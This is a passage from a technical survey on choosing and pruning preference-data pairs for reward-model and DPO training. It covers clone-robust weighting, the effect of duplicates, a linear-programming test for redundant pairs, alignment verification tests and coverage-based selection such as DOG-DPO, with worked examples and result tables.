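The clone matters in this example because people disagree, and no single set of Bradley–Terry rewards can fit the resulting circular pattern, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If one set of rewards described everyone, it would fit all the win rates, and with plenty of data and a very small penalty, the clone would make almost no difference.

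Procaccia and colleagues tested a similar case with text. They had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and also play three types of annotator with different interests. They built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. The second also included descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-clones of the food descriptions. Adding these near-clones changed the standard reward model's highest-scoring topic from romance to art.

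### Weighting instead of deleting

Their remedy is to give each response $y$ a weight $\omega(y)$ equal to the share of the feature space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. The weighted loss is

$$-\sum_{y,y'} \omega(y)\,\omega(y')\,\hat p(y \succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y \omega(y)\,r(y)^2$$

where $\hat p(y \succ y')$ is the share of votes for $y$ over $y'$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. A response far from all the others has a large weight. Exact clones split their region equally, so if A, B and C each start with a weight of one third, C and its clone have one sixth each. The weighted averages return to 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, and A wins again.

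Near-clones split a region less evenly, but their combined weight changes little. In an example on a unit square, a response at one corner has a weight of 0.375. After a near-clone appears a tenth of a side length away, the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the clone's is 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly above the initial 0.375.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones. For any tolerance $\delta$, there is a distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one changes no existing reward by more than $\delta$ and gives the clone a reward within $\delta$ of the original's. The proof assumes that each person's rewards change smoothly across the feature space and that the vote shares in the data match those in the population. In the Paris test, adding the clones hardly changed the weighted model's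 average scores for the three topics.

Deletion cannot give the same guarantee. Merging the votes on exact clones solves the problem for them, but merging approximate clones requires a similarity threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, two responses with a similarity of 0.71 count as one and two with a similarity of 0.69 count as two, so a tiny edit can change the learned rewards. Weights change gradually as responses become more similar, and weighting keeps the votes that deletion would discard.

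The theory doesn't closely match ordinary preference data, where most responses appear in only one or a few comparisons and annotators don't compare answers to different prompts. Procaccia and colleagues expect similar results for datasets with many prompts but haven't proved them. They also don't estimate how often clones cause trouble in practice. To compute the weights for the Paris descriptions, they had to choose boundaries for the feature space and sample 100,000 random points within it, though two different choices of boundaries gave similar results. A cruder alternative is to group near-copies and give each member of a group of $n$ a weight of $1/n$. This again requires a threshold for what counts as a near-copy, but a mistaken grouping only reduces a pair's weight instead of removing the pair.

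### How copies distort other scores

Copies also interfere with methods that rank examples by difficulty. The clearest experiment uses image classification, not preference data. Hindel, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Without Labels*, copied each of CIFAR10's 50,000 training images ten times, then had each method select 25,000 images for training.

Three of the methods rank images by how a model behaves on them during training. AUM measures the gap between the predicted probability of the correct class and that of the most probable other class, Forgetting counts how often the model misclassifies an image it had previously classified correctly, and EL2N measures the distance between the prediction and the label. CCS and BOSS combine difficulty scores with a rule that spreads the selection across the dataset. FreeSel and the team's own method, CoreDNA, select a varied or representative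 set of images without using labels.

| Selection method | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, ten copies of each |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| AUM | 95.2% | 31.9% |
| Forgetting | 95.1% | 62.6% |
| EL2N | 94.9% | 31.3% |
| CCS | 91.2% | 91.3% |
| BOSS | 94.3% | 92.0% |
| FreeSel | 93.4% | 92.6% |
| CoreDNA | 93.4% | 93.1% |

The three difficulty rankings lost between 32 and 65 points, while no other method in the table lost more than 2.3. Hindel and colleagues think that copies distort the difficulty estimates, but having fewer distinct images could explain much of the loss. Identical images have nearly identical scores, so the 25,000 hardest may include as few as 2,500 distinct images, compared with about 20,000 under random selection. A small set of very hard images makes poor training data even without copies. When AUM selected only 5,000 of the original images, accuracy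 was also 31.9%.

The same counting applies to preference pairs. Exact copies get the same score under any method that scores a pair only by its content, so a margin rule keeps all of them or none. The loss would probably be smaller than in the image experiment, since few preference datasets contain ten copies of every pair.

The closest evidence from preference data concerns choosing which pairs to label. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) studies summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. A common approach is to label the pairs about which a preference model is most uncertain. A model that is uncertain about one pair is usually uncertain about similar ones, so a batch chosen by individual scores tends to contain redundant pairs. The paper's method, BAL-PM, favours varied prompts as well as uncertain pairs. This supports the same explanation,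 but the redundancy arose naturally, so the experiments don't measure the effect of adding a known number of copies.

Copies also weaken some of the filters described earlier. Selective DPO measures a pair's difficulty with a model trained on the other half of the dataset. If the pair has one other copy, there is about a 50% chance in each random split that the model has already trained on that copy. With nine other copies, the chance is 99.8%. Copied pairs therefore tend to look easier than they are, and Selective DPO keeps easy pairs. Grouping copies before scoring and keeping each group on one side of any split prevents this. A reward-gap filter can also miss wrong labels that have been copied, just as it misses mistakes that many annotators share. Repeated uploads of a judgement should therefore count only once when training the filter's reward models.

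## Pairs already implied by other pairs: the geometric test

Removing a duplicate pair is safe, unless repeated labels count as votes, because its label follows from the label on the original. A pair's label can also follow from the labels on several other pairs that look nothing like it. The geometric test finds such pairs by treating each label as a constraint on the possible reward functions, and removes a pair if other labels already imply its constraint.

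### The feasible reward set

Under a linear reward with weights $w$, a pair with difference vector $z_i$ has the margin $w \cdot z_i$. A reward agrees with the label if this margin is not negative. The feasible reward set contains every $w$ that agrees with all $N$ labels:

$$\mathcal{W} = \{\, w : w \cdot z_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, N \,\}$$

Each pair rules out half of all possible weight vectors, and $\mathcal{W}$ is the set that remains. If $w$ is in $\mathcal{W}$, so is $2w$, because doubling every weight doesn't change the rankings. The all-zero vector is also always in $\mathcal{W}$, although it gives every response the same score.

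Take an invented dataset with two features, accuracy and politeness, and five pairs with these difference vectors:

$$A = (2,-1),\quad B = (-1,2),\quad C = (1,1),\quad D = (2,-1),\quad E = (0.2,\,0.1)$$

In pair A, the chosen response is much more accurate than the rejected one and slightly less polite, so the label implies that politeness counts at most twice as much as accuracy. Pair B implies the reverse, that accuracy counts at most twice as much as politeness. Together they leave a wedge of possible weights about 37 degrees wide, between the directions $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. The other three pairs don't narrow it, because D is a copy of A, C is $A + B$, and E is $\tfrac{1}{6}A + \tfrac{2}{15}B$.

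In general, a pair is implied exactly when its difference vector is a non-negative combination of the others:

$$z_k = \sum_{i \ne k} \lambda_i z_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The non-negative combinations of the other vectors form a cone. If $z_k$ lies in the cone, any reward that gives every other pair a margin of at least zero also gives this pair a margin of at least zero, because $w \cdot z_k = \sum \lambda_i (w \cdot z_i)$ with every $\lambda_i \geq 0$. If $z_k$ lies outside the cone, some flat boundary through the origin has the whole cone on one side and $z_k$ strictly on the other. The weight vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the cone's side, agrees with all the other labels and contradicts this one, so removing the pair would allow a reward that the pair currently rules out.

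The coefficients have to be non-negative. For example, A equals $C - B$, but B and C do not imply A, because the weights $(0,1)$ give B a margin of 2 and C a margin of 1 but give A a margin of −1.

Ranking several responses to one prompt produces implied pairs whatever the features are, as with the three scored UltraFeedback responses described earlier. When four responses have different scores, the three pairs of neighbours in the ranking imply the other three pairs. UltraFeedback averages 5.3 pairs per prompt, so if each prompt's labels come from one consistent set of scores, most of its prompts must contain at least one implied pair.

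### A linear program for each pair

Finding the coefficients directly is unnecessary. A linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can look for a reward that contradicts the pair while agreeing with all the rest:

$$\min_w \; w \cdot z_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot z_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every other remaining pair } i$$

Setting $w = 0$ gives a value of zero, so the minimum is never positive. If the minimum is zero, the pair is implied. If some $w$ gives a negative value, the pair has to stay. Scaling up that $w$ makes the value arbitrarily negative, so in practice each weight is limited to between −1 and 1 to keep the answer finite. For B, $w = (1,-1)$ satisfies the constraints from the other four pairs, with margins of 3, 0, 3 and 0.1, but gives B a margin of −3, so B has to stay.

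The procedure goes through the dataset once and deletes each implied pair before testing the next. If every pair were instead tested against the full dataset, A, C, D and E would all count as implied, because A and D imply each other. Removing all four together would leave only B and make the feasible set five times as wide.

Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* that a subset preserves the feasible set exactly when it contains at least one vector along every edge of the cone. In the example, the edges run along A and B. If some reward gives every pair a positive margin, one pass of the test leaves a single pair per edge, and no smaller subset preserves the feasible set.

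### The trained reward can still change

The feasible set contains all the rewards that the labels permit, but training picks only one, so preserving the set is different from preserving the trained reward. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) points out that a single comparison whose difference vector points along the true weights can leave a learner with a perfect average estimate of those weights but a great deal of uncertainty. If the true weights in the example are $(1,1)$, pair C alone gives the learner exactly the right direction but leaves half of all directions possible.

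A common way to pick a reward is to take the smallest weight vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss approaches the same direction if a linear reward can satisfy every label and training runs long enough. For the five pairs, that vector is $(3.8, 2.4)$. Deleting E changes it to $(1,1)$. E's two responses barely differ, so only large weights can give them a margin of 1, and the smallest vector that does so puts most of its weight on accuracy.

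The change in weights can reverse the ranking of a new pair. For example, a pair with a difference vector of $(-1, 1.2)$ has a margin of −0.92 under the old weights and 0.2 under the new ones. Both sets of weights agree with all five labels, so deleting E lost no ranking that the labels imply, but it did change what a model would learn.

Deleting C or D doesn't change the vector, because the remaining pairs already guarantee each a margin of at least 1. For example, if A and B each have a margin of at least 1, then C, their sum, has a margin of at least 2. E is guaranteed only $\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{2}{15} = 0.3$. A developer who wants to preserve this reward can therefore use a stricter test, requiring margins of at least 1 from the other pairs and deleting a pair only if its smallest possible margin under those constraints is also at least 1. Bharti and colleagues use the same constraints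 but delete a pair whenever its smallest margin is positive, which is enough to preserve the feasible set.

Removing pairs that even the stricter test marks as redundant still changes an ordinary training run, because developers stop training long before the weights settle into their final direction. Until then, every pair adds to the loss, including duplicates.

### From teaching agents to testing them

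The linear-programming test is a standard way to simplify systems of inequalities. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to choose examples for teaching a simulated agent. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour. If an expert takes one action where another was available, the expert's choice must lead to at least as much total reward, which gives the same form of inequality as a preference label does. Machine teaching is the reverse of the learning problem, and involves finding the smallest set of examples from which a learner would reach a known target.

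In one example, an expert agent crosses a six-cell grid of white and grey cells. Its optimal behaviour in all the cells reduces to two inequalities: white cells must not have a positive reward, and the penalty for a grey cell must be at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one.

Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), first removes the implied inequalities, then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining ones. They compared it with an earlier method that chooses demonstrations to shrink the estimated volume of the feasible set. On 20 random grids with eight features, SCOT took about a second and used about 17 state–action examples, and the resulting policy chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. The volume method, using ten million random samples, took almost three hours and stopped after about eight examples, and its policy chose a wrong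 action in 19% of states. Volumes are hard to estimate in many dimensions, and even exact volumes can be misleading. If an expert demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the feasible set has zero volume, even though it may still contain many different rewards.

When there are few features, a few examples can replace a very large number. Bharti and colleagues describe a game with six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond, in which the player must take the most valuable diamond, choosing the rightmost if there is a tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, but two demonstrations teach the whole rule if the learner's only features are the slot number and the diamond's number of edges. Bharti and colleagues prove that finding the fewest demonstrations is NP-hard in general, because each demonstration supplies several inequalities. Preference data avoid this difficulty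 because each pair supplies only one.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) used the same geometry to look for a short list of questions that would show whether any given agent shares a person's values. For their main result, they assume that the person's reward is known, that the agent always maximises a reward of its own, and that both rewards are linear in the same features. They count the agent as aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the person's.

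A reward in the feasible set does not guarantee that an agent is aligned. The all-zero reward is in the set, and an agent with that reward might do anything. Brown and colleagues therefore require strictly positive margins wherever the tester has a preference between an optimal and a suboptimal action. They prove that any rational agent whose weights meet all these conditions is aligned. The tester can check the conditions by asking for the agent's weights, its rewards, its estimates of future reward, or its preferences between sequences of actions. Using linear programming to remove conditions implied by the others shortens the test without weakening the guarantee.

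The guarantee covers only agents that pass the test, since one that fails could still be aligned. It also depends on the agent being rational. No finite number of observed actions can verify an arbitrary agent, because one that acts at random might choose well every time.

In a small grid with water to avoid, two preference questions were enough. One checked that the agent preferred reaching the goal to wandering, and the other that it preferred crossing dry cells to entering the water. A harder experiment used a driving simulator and a simulated person whose reward was hidden from the test generator. The researchers collected up to 100 answers and removed questions whose vectors pointed within about 0.8 degrees of each other. They then removed questions where the estimated difference in value was small, and finally those implied by the others. One resulting test had six questions and classified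 every sampled reward correctly.

Some of that drop from 100 to six came from the earlier steps rather than from linear programming. The six answers were enough to predict the simulated person's answers to more than 1,000 questions of the same type, which the geometry guarantees when answers contain no mistakes. A pilot with real preferences, supplied by the researchers themselves, reached at most 72% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. The researchers judged which rewards were aligned by watching one trajectory for each, a procedure they call unjustified. It is unclear from the pilot whether the lower accuracy came from inconsistent answers, unsuitable features or this rough way of judging alignment. Shortened benchmarks for language models also use fewer questions, but they have no comparable guarantee.

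### Newer work on choosing comparisons

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses the geometry to decide which comparisons to collect, not which to delete. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT to several environments and kinds of feedback, and shows that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if nothing that can happen in that environment separates certain features. Preference data have the same limitation. If the chosen and rejected responses are always equally long, you can't learn how much people care about length, however many pairs you collect.

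Their algorithm, HSCOT, first selects environments that together supply all the distinct inequalities available, then selects feedback within them. In a test with 50 small grid worlds, the learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in the ten that were held out. In a second domain, which contained lava, behaviour was close to optimal. The same number of randomly chosen queries gave worse results in both domains. For comparisons in the grid worlds, HSCOT used 6.3 environments on average and random selection used 7.2, so HSCOT's advantage came from covering the right inequalities rather than from using more environments. In the lava domain, two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched lava, so many random comparisons were useless.

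As defined, HSCOT removes duplicate inequalities from its list of targets but keeps implied ones, so covering every target is more than is needed to determine the feasible set. The teacher must also know the true reward, which a developer collecting preference data does not know.

Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, ask how many comparisons it takes to find the best item in a collection when an unknown linear function decides every comparison. Once some items have been ranked as $y_1, \dots, y_t$, the differences between neighbouring items generate a cone. If $y_{t+1} - y_1$ lies in that cone, the ranking already implies how the new item compares with the first. The *conic dimension* $k$ is the length of the longest sequence in which the ranking of the earlier items never implies how a new item compares with the first.

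The algorithm samples about $2k$ items and sorts them by asking for comparisons. It keeps the best item in the sample and discards all others in the collection that the sorted list implies are no better. Each round removes at least half of the collection on average, so finding the best of $N$ items takes on the order of $k \log k \log N$ comparisons. With $k = 20$ and a million items, that is about 1,700, up to a constant factor, whereas a search without inference needs 999,999. For items described by $n$ yes-or-no features, $k$ is at most on the order of $n \log n$. The algorithm needs so few comparisons partly because it only identifies the best item, which leaves most of the reward undetermined.

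In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) adapted this algorithm to ask people what a heart-transplant system should achieve, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or better survival after surgery. The algorithm needed about 40 questions per person. They also gave people's answers and written explanations to language models, none of which predicted preferences more accurately than the linear function. This is good evidence that linear rewards can describe real preferences over a few outcomes that people understand, but much weaker evidence that they can do so over thousands of features inside a neural network.

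Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, construct each comparison from scratch so that its boundary runs through the middle of the current feasible set. Either answer leaves some reward weights feasible, so the answers never conflict. They contrast this with preferences over a fixed dataset, where conflicts need resolving. However, a mistaken answer removes the true weights from the feasible set, and later answers never expose the mistake because every later question concerns only the weights that remain. In a fixed dataset, the pairs that the geometric test marks as redundant are the ones that could have exposed such a mistake.

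### One wrong label

Suppose the dataset gains a sixth pair, $F = (-1,-1)$, which is C with its label flipped by mistake. Now $A + B + F = 0$, so the margins of these three pairs add up to zero. Since no margin can be negative, all three must be zero, which is only possible if $w = 0$. The only feasible reward then scores all responses equally. Any pair added later counts as implied, because its margin under this reward is zero, which the constraints allow.

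The test also keeps the mislabeled pair, F. Going through the six pairs from A to F, it deletes A, C and D and keeps B, E and F. Going from F to A, it deletes C, D and E and keeps A, B and F. No order removes F, because the feasible set would no longer be empty without it. A label that contradicts a consistent set of others can never follow from them, whereas correct labels often do. Pruning noisy data this way therefore tends to raise the share of wrong labels.

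A wrong label doesn't always cause a visible conflict. If the dataset contained only B, C and a mislabelled A, whose vector is $(-2,1)$, the feasible set would still be a wedge, but it would exclude the true weights $(1,1)$.

When labels conflict, requiring margins of at least 1 makes the solver report that there is no solution instead of declaring pairs redundant. For example, the margins of A, B and F must add up to zero, so no weights can make all three at least 1. This doesn't identify the wrong label, so someone still has to clean the data, and a label filter may miss a few errors that are enough to collapse the set.

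Honest disagreement has the same effect as error. If one person prefers the first response and another prefers the second, their labels contribute $z$ and $-z$, and only rewards that score the two responses equally remain feasible. One dissenter in a hundred changes the feasible set as much as fifty would. The Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, treats the first case as a lopsided vote and the second as an even one.

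Under the Bradley–Terry model, an implied pair can have the most reliable label. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A judge orders each pair of neighbours correctly 73% of the time, and the top and bottom responses correctly 88% of the time. If the judgements are independent, both neighbouring labels are right only 53% of the time. The geometric test would still keep the two neighbouring pairs and discard the pair of top and bottom responses.

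Researchers deal with this in two ways. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) solves a linear program when it assumes noiseless preferences and fits a Bradley–Terry model otherwise. Zilberstein and colleagues allow each answer to be wrong by a small amount $\delta$, so a label requires only $w \cdot z \ge -\delta$. This changes which pairs are redundant. If A and B can each be off by $\delta$, their sum C can be off by $2\delta$, which is more than C's own label allows, so that label should stay. E can be off by only $0.3\delta$, so it is still implied. A redundancy test with this tolerance therefore keeps C and removes E, the reverse of the test that preserves the smallest weight vector.

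### Features and dimensions

Whether one pair follows from others depends on which features are used. Suppose we add response length as a third feature, and the two responses differ in length in pair C but not in A or B. Then A becomes $(2,-1,0)$, B becomes $(-1,2,0)$, and C becomes $(1,1,1)$. No combination of A and B can produce C, and C's label is the only evidence about length.

Brown and colleagues argue that linearity is less restrictive than it sounds, because a neural network can learn complicated features that a final linear layer combines. Reward models are usually built this way. If a developer trains only the last layer and freezes the rest of the network, the feasible set is exact. But training usually changes the whole network, so a pair implied under the initial features may not be implied under the final ones. For DPO, the linear form is only a local approximation.

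High dimension is another obstacle, because if the difference vectors are linearly independent, none is a combination of the others and the test deletes nothing. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model represents text with 4,096 features per position, so the difference vectors in the 2,000-pair subsets that Deng and colleagues selected could all be linearly independent. Having more pairs than features doesn't guarantee redundancy either. With three features, the vectors $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, 1)$ for different angles $\theta$ lie on the surface of a round cone. Even with a million of them, each would be an edge of the cone they generate, so removing any one would enlarge the feasible set.

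Independence also hides labeling mistakes, because when the vectors are independent, some linear reward fits any labels, even random ones. A developer with many features therefore sees no conflicts and can remove almost nothing. With few features, a developer can remove many pairs, but a single wrong label may leave no useful reward in the feasible set. The test suits small sets of reliable labels on a few well-chosen features, which is roughly what the driving and transplant studies had.

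Compressing the features makes more pairs appear redundant, including some that are not redundant under the full features. The vectors $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$ constrain the third weight in opposite directions, but dropping the third feature makes them identical. Compression also reduces the memory and computation required, which are considerable at full size. For 60,000 pairs and 4,096 features, the difference vectors take up about a gigabyte, and one pass solves 60,000 linear programs, each of which may use most of those vectors.

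A search found no published use of the linear-programming test on language-model preference pairs. The closest work selects pairs whose difference vectors point in varied directions, which tolerates noise better but gives no guarantee about the feasible set. When a judge has scored several responses to one prompt, a developer could apply the simplest version of the test, without features or a solver, by keeping only pairs of responses that are adjacent in the ranking. This would preserve the feasible set whatever features are used, but it would discard the pairs with the largest margins, which several experiments found to be the most useful for training.

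### The same pairs under other tests

The six pairs also show how the geometric test differs from methods that score or compare pairs. The table assumes that the external scorer uses the true weights $(1,1)$, which gives margins of 1 for A, B and D, 2 for C, 0.3 for E and −2 for F. Influence is the gradient similarity to a single validation pair with the vector $(1,0)$, measured at the start of training, when all weights are zero.

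| Test | What it tries to preserve | What it needs | Main cost | Pairs it removes from A–F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | The feasible reward set | Noiseless labels and fixed features | One linear program per pair | A, C and D, or C, D and E, depending on the order |
| Label | Labels that a trusted scorer agrees with | A judge or reward models | At least one scoring pass, sometimes several training runs | F |
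| Margin, keeping the largest | Clear preferences | A scorer that suits the dataset | A scoring pass, plus any training of the scorer | F first, then E |
| Margin, keeping the smallest | Pairs that the scorer finds difficult | Usually a DPO-trained scorer | The same | C first |
| Influence | Low loss on a validation set | A model and validation pairs | A gradient for every pair | B and F |
| Duplicate | One record of each pair | A key or a similarity threshold | Text matching or an embedding pass | A or D, and possibly C or E |

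The influence result arises because the validation pair tests only accuracy, while B rewards politeness at accuracy's expense. A training step on B alone therefore raises the validation loss, even though B has a correct label and A and B together imply the validation pair. The geometric test keeps B in either order. Without B, the first five pairs would allow a reward that ignores politeness or even penalises it.

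The duplicate test removes C or E only if it compares difference vectors and uses a loose threshold. The cosine between their difference vectors is 0.95, well above the 0.70 threshold that Zhou and Li used for prompts. Merging C and E doesn't change the feasible set, since A and B imply both, but the trained reward depends on which one remains.

Compute requirements are harder to compare because they grow in different ways. Influence needs a gradient through the whole network for each pair. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* kept this manageable by using only pairs in which at least one summary had 24 tokens or fewer. The geometric test needs only one pass through the network, to extract the features, but each linear program grows with the size of the dataset. With a few features and a few hundred pairs, it would be among the least compute-intensive tests in the table, but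 on a full preference dataset it could easily be the most compute-intensive.

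## Keeping a varied set of tasks and directions

The geometric test gives an exact guarantee, but noisy labels and thousands of features make it impractical for most preference datasets. A looser goal is *coverage*, which is how fully a subset represents the tasks in the whole dataset, or the directions of its difference vectors. Random selection covers common tasks well but rare ones badly. If a developer keeps a random 10% of the pairs, a task with only ten pairs has about a 35% chance of losing all of them.

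### Why coverage differs from implication

One common measure of coverage is the volume that the selected difference vectors span. For two vectors, this is the area of the parallelogram they form, which is large when the vectors are long and point in different directions. In the earlier example about accuracy and politeness, pair A was $(2,-1)$, B was $(-1,2)$ and C was $(1,1)$. Any two of them span an area of 3, so all three choices score the same, but only A and B together preserve the feasible reward set. Keeping A and C instead widens the wedge of possible weights from about 37 degrees to 108.

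The geometric test can also reduce the range of tasks in a dataset. It would delete every coding pair if pairs about other subjects implied them under the chosen features, and the model would have no coding examples to train on.

Replacing a difference vector $z$ with $-z$ doesn't change the volume, so this kind of coverage doesn't depend on which response the annotator preferred. A developer can therefore plan for coverage before collecting any labels, but a rule based on coverage alone can't detect a wrong label.

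### Directions shared by several datasets

DOG-DPO, a method by Zhang and colleagues, picks a varied subset from several safety datasets at once. Their pool holds about 259,000 pairs from five sources. Half come from CValues-English, and only 6,410 come from Egida, a dataset for training models to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training).

The method starts with a frozen copy of the model that DPO will later train. It averages the model's last-layer vectors over each response and subtracts one average from the other to get the difference vector. Principal component analysis then finds, for each dataset, the 50 directions along which its difference vectors vary most. The directions from the largest dataset form a shared subspace, called the anchor. For every other dataset, the method removes whatever the anchor already contains:

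$$R_v = (I - BB^{\top})\,U_v$$

The columns of $B$ are the anchor directions, and the columns of $U_v$ are the directions of dataset $v$. Suppose the anchor directions are the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and another dataset's main direction is $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Removing the part that lies along the anchor directions leaves $(0, 0, 0.8)$, so the third axis becomes a direction specific to that dataset.

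A list of numbers $\phi_i$ then describes each pair. Each number is the squared component of the difference vector along one anchor or dataset-specific direction, and the length of the list, $q_i$, measures the pair's strength. The algorithm adds one pair at a time, mainly by looking for the largest increase in the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix with the entries

$$L_{ij} = q_i\,q_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

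The exponential is a similarity between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls with distance. Suppose the subset contains one pair. A candidate with strength 2 and a similarity of 0.99 to that pair multiplies the determinant by $2^2(1-0.99^2) \approx 0.08$. A candidate with strength 1 and a similarity of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.75, so the algorithm ranks the weaker but more distinctive pair higher. Strength by itself has a weight of 0.1 in each candidate's score.

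Squaring the components discards their signs, so within the anchor dataset, a pair and the same pair with its label flipped get identical features. The algorithm then treats one as a copy of the other and could keep the mislabeled one. A developer should therefore filter the labels first.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models on 30,000 selected pairs, 11.6% of the pool. In the table, robustness is the average share of failed attacks across four benchmarks (AutoDAN, WildJailbreak, JailbreakBench and HarmBench). Utility is the average score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which concerns toxic language.

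| Training pairs | Gemma 3 1B: robustness | Gemma 3 1B: utility | Llama 3.2 3B: robustness | Llama 3.2 3B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 41.0% | 74.6% | 52.5% |
| 30,000, random | 69.2% | 43.5% | 81.1% | 54.1% |
| 30,000, by clustering | 74.9% | 48.7% | 89.8% | 57.0% |
| 30,000, by strength alone | 76.9% | 46.2% | 96.1% | 57.2% |
| 30,000, DOG-DPO | 77.3% | 47.1% | 96.6% | 57.6% |
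| All 259,000 | 74.4% | 45.9% | 97.7% | 60.3% |

On Llama, the subset kept 95% of the robustness that full training added but only 66% of the added utility. Most of the loss was on TruthfulQA, where the model scored 58.9%, compared with 63.8% after full training. A random subset of the same size kept 28% of the added robustness. The DOG-DPO model refused harmless prompts about as often as the full-data model, so its robustness didn't come from refusing more of everything. Selection and training together took under two hours, compared with almost 13 hours for training on the whole pool.

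Gemma did better on both measures when trained on the subset than on the full pool. Coverage can't explain this, because the full pool covers everything that the subset does. Training on the full pool took nearly nine times as many steps, which may have been too many for such a small model, or some of the omitted pairs may have made the model worse. The paper reports that DOG-DPO has the best utility among the selection methods that need little compute, but ordinary clustering scored higher.

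The determinant mattered most for small subsets. With 10,000 pairs, Llama's robustness was 95.6% for DOG-DPO and 90.8% for ranking by strength alone, but with 30,000 pairs the gap was only half a percentage point. The strength ranking scales its scores within each dataset, which helps stop one source from dominating. In a separate test that selected pairs by strength alone without this scaling, the AutoDAN attack succeeded 21.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the scaled ranking. Much of the benefit may therefore come from balancing the datasets.

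All five datasets concern safety, where the chosen and rejected responses usually differ sharply. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the method on subtler preferences.

### Choosing comparisons before anyone labels them

DOG-DPO's determinant comes from experimental design, a branch of statistics that is usually about choosing which measurements to take. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) applies it to choosing response pairs before they are labelled. Generating responses is cheap and labelling them is expensive, so a developer can generate eight responses to a prompt, which gives 28 possible pairs, and pay annotators to compare only the most informative ones.

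A *design* $D$ gives each possible pair a probability of selection. If the model is linear in its features, the information from an average comparison is

$$\Sigma_D = \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[z z^{\top}\big]$$

A second matrix, $I$, records how much the model's own responses to the same prompt vary in each direction, and so how much an error in that direction would change its behaviour. Han and colleagues measure quality by reward minus the usual penalty for drift. They prove an upper bound on how far a DPO-trained model falls short of the best possible one after $n$ labels, and a lower bound that holds for any training method on average over possible true rewards. Both bounds are proportional to

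$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

where the dagger marks an inverse taken only over directions that comparisons can reveal.

Suppose there are two directions, with entries of 9 and 1 in $I$, and each comparison is informative about only one of them. If a share $p$ of the labels goes to the first direction, the trace is proportional to $9/p + 1/(1-p)$. An even split gives 20. The best split puts three quarters of the labels on the first direction and gives 16, so it reaches the same bound with 20% fewer labels. The trace grows without limit as either share approaches zero, so a good design needs some labels on every direction in which the model's behaviour varies.

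The proofs assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the language model can represent the ideal policy, and that every prompt has responses that differ in each learnable direction. The design must give all those directions some coverage, and DPO's expected loss must have a single minimum, a condition a neural network may not meet. The best design also depends on the ideal policy, which nobody knows before collecting labels. Han and colleagues use the reference model instead, and their guarantee depends on how far it is from the ideal policy.

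In simulations that satisfied these assumptions, the substitute worked about as well as the ideal design and better than choosing pairs uniformly or favouring the responses most probable under the reference model. In a test with GPT-2 and film reviews, training on 175 selected comparisons gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and drift than training on the first 175 in the pool. On Anthropic-HH, the team selected 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, its answers won more often than those of a model trained on the same number of pairs from the start of the file. This control is weak because, if the file groups pairs by source, the first half lacks some sources, and almost any mixed sample might beat it.

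The Anthropic-HH pairs already had labels, so that experiment tested deletion. Before labelling, a developer can generate new responses to fill a gap or ask several people about the same pair. Someone pruning a finished dataset can do neither, but can check the labels for mistakes. Leaving a pair unlabelled saves an annotator's time, whereas deleting a labelled pair saves only compute and discards evidence that someone has already paid for. Under this theory's assumptions, each additional pair adds information, so the theory gives no reason to expect a subset to beat the full dataset, although one did for Gemma.

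Deletion can also bias the labels that remain. When developers use a design to choose pairs before annotators label them, the labels are a fair sample of what annotators prefer. Keeping only the labels that match a reward model's predictions skews that sample. Developers can avoid this bias by ignoring the labels when deciding which pairs to delete, but the mislabelled pairs then stay in the dataset.

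### Covering tasks

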